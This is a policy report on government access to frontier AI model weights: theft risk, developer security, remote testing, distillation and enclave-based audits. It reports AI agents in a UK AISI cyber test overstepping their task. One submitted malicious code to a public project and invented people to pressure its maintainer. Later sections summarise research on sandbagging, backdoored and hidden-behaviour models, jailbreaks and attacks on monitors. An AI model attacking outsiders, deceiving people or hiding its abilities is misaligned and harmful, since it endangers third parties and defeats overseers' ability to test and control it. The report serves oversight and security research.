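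None of these incidents was a reported theft of weights. The models sent commands out of their test environments, but their weights stayed in place. In the Hugging Face attack, though, OpenAI was wrong about whether one of its systems could reach the internet, and its monitoring missed the traffic for days. A thief with a fast connection needs only hours to copy a model's weights. The attack shows why a developer's description of its own network needs checking, but it doesn't show that a theft of weights would have gone unnoticed, because OpenAI may watch the computers that store its weights much more closely than it watched that sandbox.

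### Does weak security make a second copy harmless?

A government copy adds less risk of theft if foreign spies are already likely to steal the weights from the developer. If that theft were almost certain, the copy would add almost no risk.

But it requires near certainty. The table shows how much the second copy adds to the risk of theft at different levels of security, assuming that the weights are equally easy to steal from the agency and the developer and that the two thefts are independent.

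| Yearly chance of theft from each | Chance with developer's copy only | Chance with both copies | Added by the second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 9 points |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 21 points |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 99% | 99% | 99.99% | 1 point |

The second copy adds the most risk when security is mediocre and each copy has an even chance of being stolen within the year. If each copy has the same independent chance *p* of being stolen, the second adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the risk of theft, which is greatest when *p* is a half. Someone who thinks a leading state has an even chance of stealing OpenAI's weights this year should therefore worry more about a similarly guarded second copy than someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent.

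Whether the two thefts are independent matters more here than it did with a well-guarded agency. A second copy with a 50 per cent chance of being stolen adds nothing to the overall risk if the same hackers would succeed against both targets or neither, and adds 50 percentage points if their successes never coincide. The actual increase is probably somewhere between, because a state with excellent hackers will be good at attacking both targets, while a particular insider or forgotten backup exists at only one of them.

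A single figure for the chance of theft also hides differences between thieves. At SL3, a developer is much more exposed to states than to criminals. Suppose a criminal group has a 2 per cent chance of stealing the model from the developer and a 10 per cent chance of stealing it from a poorly defended agency. The agency's copy raises the chance that the group gets the model from 2 to 11.8 per cent, whether or not foreign spies have already stolen it. Theft by criminals could still do great harm after theft by spies, because spies would probably keep the model to themselves, while criminals might sell or publish it.

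So the low ratings are a poor argument either for sending the weights to an agency or for leaving developers alone. At a 50% chance of theft, most of the danger comes from the developer's own copy, and the remedy for that is better security at the developer.

### Can developers protect their weights?

People have long disagreed about whether AI companies can protect their models from sophisticated states. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks they can't, or could do so only by slowing research too much to be worth it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage concedes a good deal to this view. An attacker needs to succeed only once. Restricting staff access to a model slows their work, and no company can accept losing half its speed when its closest competitor is a few months behind. Requiring security clearances for everyone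 would exclude many foreign researchers the companies depend on. Brundage also expects most training methods to leak, because an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two.

Brundage thinks weights are different because they are large and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. Customers and most researchers need only a model's answers, or the ability to train it further through a controlled interface. A company could therefore keep the file in a data centre whose cables carry only approved kinds of traffic, and require several people to agree before anyone moves it out. Brundage cites nuclear weapons and the secret keys that underpin secure websites as things people have guarded successfully for decades.

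A frontier model's size slows down a thief, but it also makes the weights harder to lock away than a cryptographic key. A key is tiny and can stay inside one specially built device, called a hardware security module, while a frontier model has to be loaded onto many chips at once, often at several sites. Mitch and colleagues note that nobody has yet scaled these modules to frontier models.

Arnold and Brundage agree more than their tone suggests. Both think current defences would fail against a determined state, and both want the government to help. Arnold thinks the most dangerous models need audited data centres, cleared staff and a classification system like the one for state secrets. Brundage would concentrate on the weights and try to lower the cost of protecting them through shared research. They disagree mainly about how much a company can secure while still working like a company,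 and neither has experimental evidence to settle the question.

If Brundage is right, there is an extra reason not to transfer weights, because the plan depends on keeping them where the company controls every way they could leave. A law requiring regular transfers would force the company to keep opening a way out. The agency would also need its own military-grade site if the pessimists are right, and it would face the same attackers.

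### Help that does not need a copy

Reaching SL4 or SL5 may require things a company can't buy. The Cipher Brief argues that AI companies lack the tools and legal authority to resist a foreign state alone. It also reports that some experts think no commercial product can protect an internet-connected system from a state attacker. Rich companies like OpenAI and Google can hire former spies, but those hires don't have access to current classified reports or the authority to search government databases.

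Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025 about what would help. Few of them worked at AI companies at the time, so the answers may not represent what developers want. The study identifies three main kinds of assistance.

**Threat intelligence.** Agencies can warn a company that a particular state is targeting it and explain how that state's hackers work. Interviewees complained that this information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that dealing with so many agencies was confusing. One wanted fewer technical details, which companies can often find themselves, and more assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. The study recommends a single agency as the point of contact, and either security clearances for some company staff or declassified summaries.

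**Security testing.** Government red teams, which attack a network with its owner's permission, can use classified reports to copy foreign spies' methods. They can also run longer tests. CISA's team once spent eight months testing a federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three. CISA offers such tests free to some private organisations, and the NSA tests defence contractors. But the government's teams are short of staff, and CISA's shrank in early 2025. Companies may also hesitate to show officials weaknesses that could lead to new regulation.

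The government could help the developer vet employees in sensitive jobs by investigating them, or by checking their names against its databases and telling the developer only whether they passed. Watch-list checks on people at chemical plants found at least ten with suspected links to terrorism. Requiring full clearances would exclude foreign citizens and add to an existing clearance backlog.

None of these requires an agency to hold the weights. They still carry smaller risks, because a red team's report explains how to break into the company, and agencies would have to guard it carefully. Some of this help may already be coming, since the presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to improve the security of data centres and advanced AI.

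### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and health regulation

Voluntary help reaches only the companies that want it. Mitch and colleagues compared seven sets of American security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health records, to see what makes other companies comply. They found that rules worked less well when the regulator lacked staff or legal authority, or when nobody independently checked the companies.

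| Setting | How the regulator checks | What RAND found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Licences, reports of security problems, inspections of plants with repeated or serious ones | Reports help inspectors decide where to go |
| Chemical plants | Reviews of each plant's security plan against 18 goals | Cybersecurity guidance went unrevised for more than a decade; the law lapsed in 2023 |
| Health records | At first mostly self-assessment, later some audits | Audits found widespread failures; investigators fell to 60 at one point, for over a million organisations |
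| Defence contractors | At first self-certification, later outside assessments for many | A 2019 audit found missing basics, such as multifactor authentication |

The health and defence cases are the most relevant to AI. In both, organisations vouched for their own security, and auditors later found that many lacked basic protections. Frontier developers are now in a similar position. They have published frameworks, but there are no public audits. They may be more honest or more competent than a small clinic because they have more money and expertise, but defence contractors also had good reasons to protect the sensitive information they held.

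The nuclear case shows that a regulator can exercise strong oversight without taking custody of what it regulates. Inspectors go to the reactor, and the fuel stays there. The chemical programme also left the chemicals at the plants, but it collected the plants' security plans in one online tool, which an intruder reached in 2024. An AI security regulator would need to avoid collecting information about developers' weaknesses in one place like this.

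Mitch and colleagues expect a regime with legal force to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden. Their version would include inspections, government attempts to break in and the power to suspend a developer's operations. They could not establish which existing regime protects best, because too little data on results is public. They also warn that strict rules can lead companies to focus on formal compliance rather than security, and that regulators may lack the expertise to keep up with AI. However, an inspector checking locks and logs can do the job without running the model, unlike a tester looking for dangerous abilities.

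## How do governments test models without holding the weights, and what can still leak?

Officials testing for dangerous abilities have to run the model, but they can run it on the developer's computers. The developer gives the testers an account, they send questions over a network, and the weights stay where they are. Published descriptions of tests by CAISI and UK AISI are consistent with this arrangement. Someone could still steal a tester's login or notes, and a model under test can do damage from the tester's machines, as one did at UK AISI in July 2026.

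### What developers have given the testers

Neither institute can force a developer to cooperate. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. It already had them with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). CAISI has since taken its third name, which is also the title of its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

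Two company posts from September 2025 give the most detail about what testers receive. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tried to hijack ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a customer's behalf. CAISI got early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. From May to August, UK AISI attacked the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. For this work, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and "helpful-only" models, which have some guardrails removed. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts and let the testers read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse.

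Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. Both institutes got model versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. They could see the score that Anthropic's filters gave each message, and they received internal documents about the filters' design and known weaknesses. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and safeguard details from both companies. In 2026, UK AISI tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether the models would sabotage safety research.

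| Test | Tester | What the developer provided | Safeguards switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Early access, then the released product | None reported |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, May to August 2025 | UK AISI | Safeguard prototypes and helpful-only variants | Some guardrails, and account bans |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Both | Several versions, before and after release | From none to all |
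| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, 2026 | UK AISI | Pre-release snapshots | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | UK AISI | Versions not on general sale | Cyber filters |

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted at least three months, much longer than the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. Anthropic describes its collaboration as ongoing. So a testing account may be open for most of the year, even if each model is tested for only a few weeks.

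Neither institute seems to have said publicly that it holds the weights of a closed frontier model. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had "turned over their models", but the companies' own posts mention only access. Anthropic's August 2026 rules for outside testers also suggest that this access is remote. By default, the rules allow the test environment only one outside connection, to the model's API, which a tester with its own copy of the model would not need. This evidence is indirect and doesn't rule out an exceptional transfer like the one to Los Alamos.

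The institutes can, however, download open-weight models like anyone else. CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and the two institutes assessed Kimi K3 together that summer. A thief who stole a government copy of either model would get only what is already free to download.

The testers improved the companies' security. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a trick for hijacking the AI. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of other weaknesses.

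These repairs protect customers and make the models harder to misuse, but none of the published flaws was in the systems that store weights, so the repairs are weak evidence that testing reduces the developer's own risk of weight theft. Another UK AISI project is more relevant to that risk. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally, and better monitors could help a company catch an AI agent misusing its access to sensitive systems.

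### A remote test, step by step

The details vary between developers. The sequence below combines what the companies and UK AISI have published with ordinary practice for online software.

A test begins when the developer creates an account for the institute and issues an API key, a long password that a program sends with every request. A thief might trick a tester into revealing the key or find it in a carelessly shared file. The developer can make a stolen key less useful by accepting it only from the institute's network addresses. The developer can also cancel the key in minutes, but only once someone notices the theft. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview was still using it two weeks later.

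Next, the developer loads the test version onto its own computers under a name that only the testers' account can use. It can weaken the safeguards by switching off the filters that run beside the model, which changes a setting for one account and creates no new file. It can also provide a helpful-only variant, which may be a separate set of weights with the refusals already trained out. A thief who broke into the developer's systems would prefer that file to the ordinary one. Government testing adds to this danger only if the developer would not have made the variant for its own tests. When the test ends, the developer can withdraw the version from the account and delete any file it made for the test.

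The testers then connect the model to their own environment. For plain questions, this might be a laptop. For a cyberattack test, the institute builds a sandbox with hacking tools and a simulated network to attack. The developer runs the model, but the commands it writes run on the institute's machines. If the API key is inside the sandbox, the model or any malicious software it downloads might find it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore tells testers to keep keys outside. A small program at the edge of the sandbox can add the key to each request on its way to the developer. If something goes wrong, the testers can shut down the sandbox, and the developer can stop answering requests.

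Both sides collect records during a test. The developer can usually see the prompts, which may reveal what officials are worried about. The institute keeps the answers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts, containing close to four million messages, after the July incident. A spy who copied such an archive might find a good guide to what each model can do, and working attacks written by models without their usual filters.

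Stolen transcripts are the hardest of these losses to undo, because nobody can get them back. They are far less useful to a thief than stolen weights, however, because they contain only answers to questions that someone has already asked. An institute can also limit the damage by deleting the most dangerous answers once it has scored them.

The results need at least as much protection as the transcripts, because a report may describe a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards) before the developer has fixed it. The jailbreak is less useful to a thief once it is fixed. The fix took one business day for CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. It probably took much longer for one jailbreak the institutes found in Claude's defences, because Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response.

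When testing ends, the developer cancels the keys and withdraws the test version, and the institute deletes or archives its records. A forgotten key is dangerous in the same way as a forgotten backup, but it is easier to deal with. The developer can check its own list of keys and cancel any that nobody needs, without relying on an agency's assurance that it has deleted everything.

#### How much a testing account adds

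Some invented figures illustrate the scale of the risk. Suppose 30 testers each have a 1-in-200 chance per year of having their login stolen. The chance of at least one stolen login is then about 14 per cent over a year, or 1.2 per cent during a 30-day test. If one in a hundred of these thieves finds the further flaw needed to get from the account to the weights, the test adds about 0.01 percentage points to the risk of weight theft. A well-guarded agency copy kept for the same 30 days would add about 0.15 points, roughly twelve times as much.

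The result depends mostly on the one-in-a-hundred figure. That figure may be too high, because millions of customers already have accounts with these companies, and any easy path from an account to the weights would be open to all of them. It could be too low if the developer runs test versions on hastily built systems without the protections of its public service.

A testing account is also too slow to steal a large file. A model that writes 100 tokens a second sends out at most about 200 bytes a second, since a token chosen from a vocabulary of 160,000 carries about two bytes. Even if an intruder got the developer's system to output the weights in its answers, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take about 250 years to send over one session. A thousand simultaneous sessions would cut that to three months, so a developer has good reason to limit how many sessions a testing account can open.

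### Testing on the developer's premises

The companies' posts do not mention officials testing models at a developer's office, but the SAFE AI draft would put evaluators inside companies. An on-site test would probably follow much the same stages as a remote one, except that evaluators would get a building pass instead of an API key.

Before the visit, the agency names its testers and the developer decides what each may see. The main risk at this stage is from insiders, and background checks can miss one like Charles Littlejohn, the IRS contractor. A developer can rely less on these checks by having visitors work in pairs or alongside its own staff, which is harder to arrange when the testers are in another city.

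Testers on site use the developer's workstation and leave their phones and drives outside. If the workstation shows them only their prompts and the model's answers, they have no more access to the weights than a remote tester. White-box tools would give them more, although the developer can configure some of these tools to return measurements instead of the raw weights.

Testing a model on the company's computers can also expose the government's secrets. Testers checking whether the model can help design a weapon may enter classified questions, which an intruder on the company's network or an employee without a clearance could read. An agency might therefore have its own security reason to prefer running the tests on government machines.

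The most important check happens when testers leave with their results. A ten-megabyte report is more than 150,000 times smaller than Kimi K3's weights, so a guard or program checking only file size would catch someone carrying out the whole model but miss a page of notes about how the company trains its models. Ding's theft from Google involved documents of that kind.

After the visit, the developer cancels the visitor's pass and wipes the workstation. This ends the visitor's access, but they still remember what they learned. If a visitor smuggles out the weights, the developer has lost them as surely as if it had sent the agency a copy. Working on site lets the developer control the doors, drives and cables that a visitor could use to take the weights, and it leaves no remote login for a hacker to steal.

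### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, doesn't require access to the original's weights. A rival collects the original model's answers to a set of questions, then adjusts its own model's weights to make those answers more likely when it is given the same questions. The rival's model learns the behaviour that the questions drew out and may be poor at everything else.

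Researchers led by Nicholas Carlini went further in 2024 and recovered some of the actual weights of production models through their public interfaces. Their method relied on the last step of a language model's calculation. The model holds a list of *d* numbers, *h*, that summarises the text so far. It multiplies *h* by a table of weights, *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and gets a score for every token:

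*s* = *Wh*.

All of the scores, perhaps 100,000 of them, come from the same *d* numbers. The researchers collected many lists of scores and counted how many were independent of one another, which gave them *d*. The same lists also gave them *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates. They extracted this layer from two of OpenAI's older models for under $20, and estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

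OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The attack would not have yielded a working model, because it recovers only the last layer. With a vocabulary of 160,000 and a *d* of 10,000, that layer has 1.6 billion weights, or about 0.06 per cent of a model the size of Kimi K3. The attack could matter for government testing if a developer gave testers the detailed scores that it now withholds from customers, but a thief with the testers' login would still get only the last layer.

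Imitation has since become the larger concern. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used answers from OpenAI's models for training. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to draw out Gemini's reasoning. These companies have a commercial interest in accusing their rivals of copying, though American security agencies made a similar accusation in September.

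A government testing account would add little to copying on this scale. Anthropic's figures work out to about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, so the copiers got their data by opening thousands of accounts. UK AISI's archive of four million messages, collected over many tests, contains at most two million exchanges, an eighth of what Anthropic said the three companies had collected.

A tester's answers can be more valuable than a customer's, because they may come from an unreleased model or one without its filters. But Anthropic also lets some other users access models without the usual output filters, after checking who they are and how they protect information. Invited organisations, for example, received Mythos 5 without the filters built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. The main advantage a rival could get only from a tester is therefore early access to an unreleased model's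 answers, and it would lose most of that advantage on release day, when it could buy them. The greater worry about a stolen testing account is that an intruder could use the answers directly, for example to attack a company.

### The UK AISI test of July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs that the institute carried out to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The runs used seven models, including Claude Mythos 5 (43 runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (35 runs). In each run, an AI agent had to solve a hacking challenge from inside a virtual machine that separated it from the institute's other systems. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

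In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the challenge and acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the tenth. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

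The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The alarm came from general network monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked.

The testers had deliberately left the internet open, so the agents did not break out of the sandbox. UK AISI partly blamed its own testing. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. The testers had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The institute also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

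None of this involved the theft of weights, and remote testing kept the weights off UK AISI's machines. The agents could send files from those machines to the internet, so the same connection could have carried the weights out if they had been there. Over three days, even a moderately fast connection could transfer a file the size of Kimi K3. A careful agency would keep weights well away from such a sandbox, and a transfer that large might have been detected sooner. Still, a capable institute had an open connection on the system where it ran its most dangerous tests, and did not realise for three days how its agents were using it.

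#### New rules for testers

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had resumed most of its work, with help from the NCSC. Before resuming, it tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and revised how it designs them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI had already said that testers would in future have to justify internet access each time they wanted it.

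Anthropic had a similar problem with another outside tester. In the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July, its models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured the tester's environment. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, which may have made real websites look like part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on a single layer of defence, and asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

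- Run cyber tests in a sealed sandbox with no internet by default, and check the seal before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the challenge has a solution, because agents look for other routes when it doesn't.
- Write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
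- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Instructions alone are not enough to contain a model during testing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The sandbox therefore has to contain the model however it behaves, as AISI (2026) concluded in its summary of the work.

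These practices would also make weight theft a little less likely, since a key kept outside a sealed sandbox is harder to steal. They also make the tests somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker has internet access. Exceptions are possible, but for pre-release models Anthropic wants to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted limits.

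After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models until the new practices were in place. It could do that because the models ran on computers it controlled. If the testers had held copies of the weights, Anthropic could only have asked them to stop.

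## Which tests need more than remote questions, and can they run without a copy leaving?

Some tests are harder to run while the developer keeps control of the model. An official may want to retrain the model, look inside it while it runs, or check that the company has released the same model it submitted. An agency with classified test questions may refuse to send them to a company. These are possible reasons to ask for the weights, but a test usually needs only a computer that can use the weights, and the agency doesn't have to own that computer.

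### What questions and answers can miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on black-box tests. Testers can't try every possible question and have to guess which ones matter, so their tests can reveal faults but can't rule them out. For example, a model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and testers who never type the phrase will never see it. A developer that knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

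With white-box access, testers can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. They can read or alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes while handling a prompt. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples.

Casper and colleagues list which tests each level of access allows. With "de facto white-box" access, testers can run any analysis they like through the developer's interface but cannot copy the weights. This allows every white-box test on the list. The practical difficulty is designing an interface that is both flexible and secure, which Casper and colleagues call an open research problem.

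*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box tests. It treats them as the minimum for any audit and notes that they show how a system behaves in practice while avoiding some of the risks of deeper access. Developers have mostly allowed only that minimum. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) described outsiders' access to models' internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion.

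### Retraining a model that hides its ability

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, used a contest to find out whether testers would notice. A red team prepared five models. Two were versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 that sandbagged by imitating a model with 8 billion weights unless the prompt contained a hidden signal. One, Cedar, underperformed on a wide range of tests, and the other, Oak, only on hacking challenges. The remaining three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

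A blue team spent 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It judged all three honest models deceptive and recommended only Cedar, a deceptive model, for release. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time it identified Cedar as deceptive, but it still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

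The result was better than that score suggests, because later analysis found that training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. The blue team had run out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, where it would probably have exposed Oak. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But training still gives officials a better estimate of what the model can do, which is what they need when testing for dangerous abilities. Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging planted by researchers may be easier to undo than sandbagging a model develops on its own.

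*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) gives another reason to retrain. It found that the success of some attacks on a model's weights or activations correlated with the success of prompt attacks the testers had held back. Fine-tuning on a few examples could therefore give a conservative estimate of how well the model would resist jailbreaks nobody has found yet.

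The agency can do all of this without holding the model's weights. Testers can send the developer a few examples, and the developer can train a temporary version of the model on them, let the testers question it and then delete it. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in much the same way. The temporary version may no longer refuse harmful requests, so the developer has to guard it as carefully as any other privileged version.

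### Reading a model's internal activity

The experimental case for looking inside models is weaker. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models and trained them not to confess. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI investigator tried to identify each model's behaviour with different tools, making 16 attempts per model with each tool and up to ten guesses per attempt.

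With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best black-box tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue. White-box tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but one tool, which altered activations to make the target more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes neglected a useful tool or could not tell its useful results from noise, so a human expert might do better with the same tools.

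*How to train your model organism* (2026) also reported mixed results from tests on medical models with planted biases. All three of its white-box tools helped an AI auditor find racial bias, but altering activations made age bias harder to find.

So an agency would find it hard to justify taking the weights by saying it must read a model's internals. The best black-box tools do need more access than a public chat window gives, because the tester must be able to write the start of the model's reply or send text without the usual chat format. A developer can enable both for a testing account.

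### Checking that the tested model is the released one

A company could submit a cautious model for testing and release a less cautious one, or update the model after the test. Either change is hard to detect from outside. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that works reliably against a determined provider. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that a dishonest provider could recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

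A provider could also swap models for only a small share of requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) treats as the hard case. If it substitutes 1 per cent of replies at random, someone who asks 100 questions has a 37 per cent chance of getting no replies from the substitute. The method in *API-TAIL* compares the provider's replies with those of a trusted copy that the auditor runs, so an agency using it could have a reason to keep the weights after testing.

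A hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, would serve the same purpose without a second copy. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can rebuild the weights from it. The agency could record the hash of the model it tested and compare it with the hash of the model the company later serves. But somebody has to compute the second hash on the company's machines, and a dishonest company could report the old one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* therefore describes proof from the hardware itself as the strongest option.

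### Classified questions

Executive Order 14409 created a classified process that puts a different kind of pressure on developers, because an agency may not want them to read its questions.

Even unclassified questions lose their value if they leak, because a model trained on them will get an inflated score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that high-stakes tests have traditionally required either the evaluator to hand over the questions or the developer to hand over the weights. An agency that can't share its questions will be tempted to demand the weights. OpenAI delivered weights to Los Alamos by the same logic, because they had to go to a computer on a classified network.

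There is little public evidence that copies of frontier weights have left developers for testing. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, knew of no outside evaluator that had received readable frontier weights so that it could keep its test questions private. There are also at least three ways to run such tests without a copy leaving the developer.

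| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Where the weights are | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the agency's network | The agency | With the agency, as a second copy | Theft from the agency |
| Cleared staff at the developer | A few employees | With the developer | Employees may reveal the questions |
| Secure room at the developer | Visiting officials | On an isolated machine at the developer's site | Questions and weights share the same drives |
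| Jointly controlled computer | The agency | Encrypted, and readable only inside a protected chip | Physical attacks and trust in the chip maker |

If the developer already employs staff with security clearances, the simplest option is for them to run the agency's questions on a machine approved for classified work and return the answers. The agency has to trust them not to share the questions with colleagues who train the next model, and the clearance backlog limits how many people can do this.

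Officials can put their questions to the model themselves in a secure room. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. An isolated machine in the room would need its own copy of the weights, but that copy would stay at the developer's guarded site. After the tests, officials might take the drives, and the weights with them, because drives that have held classified data normally stay under government control until someone wipes or destroys them by an approved method. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to destroy the drives on site with both present.

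The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes appointing federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors under the executive order, which would provide another source of cleared testers. These centres already have technical staff and secure buildings, and don't depend on developers for money. If they tested models in their own buildings, a contractor rather than an agency would hold the second copy. Sending their staff to the developer's secure room would avoid the need for a second copy.

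*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, urges governments not to let security concerns block safety-critical tests. It recommends shared definitions of the levels of access, which would at least make it harder for a request for deeper testing to become a request for a copy of the weights.

### A computer that neither side has to trust

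The jointly controlled computer depends on confidential computing. The processor encrypts part of its memory, called an enclave, with a key that the machine's owner cannot read. Trask and colleagues describe one way to test a model inside an enclave, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe another. With some differences of detail, both work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it.
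2. One side starts an enclave with software that both have agreed on. The machine computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads.
3. The processor signs the hashes with a key that depends on secrets the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed report is called an attestation. It includes a new public key, whose private half never leaves the enclave, and a random number from whoever is checking, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
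4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If they match, the developer encrypts the key to the weights so that only this enclave can open it. The agency sends its questions under the same protection.
5. The enclave runs a fixed test program. It has no screen, keyboard or remote login, so the owner can switch it off but cannot watch the test or change it.
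6. The program sends out only the results that both sides agreed to release, such as a score. The enclave then shuts down, and the key to its memory disappears.

An attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. A test program that printed the weights would pass every hardware check, so the developer has to read the agency's code before approving it, and the agency has to read the developer's. Because either side's code may contain secrets, Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code while an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

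A fixed program works best for a fixed list of questions. In an open-ended hacking test, the testers change their approach as they go and the agent may need dozens of tools, so the two sides would have to approve far more code. A single score is also a poor guide to why a model failed. The agency could ask for the model's full answers, which would reveal little about the weights, but the developer would want to be sure that the answers contained no hidden information.

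The same hardware can show that a released model is the one that was tested. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes a signed record linking the model's hash to its test result, and users can check that their answers come from a model with that hash. Developers often compress a model before release, which changes the hash, so the compression also happens inside an enclave, which signs a record linking the two versions.

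### Trials so far

Government testers have already tried the method on a small scale. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot that OpenMined ran with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. It put no real secrets at risk, because it used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of AISI's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the test, even though they were all on the same call.

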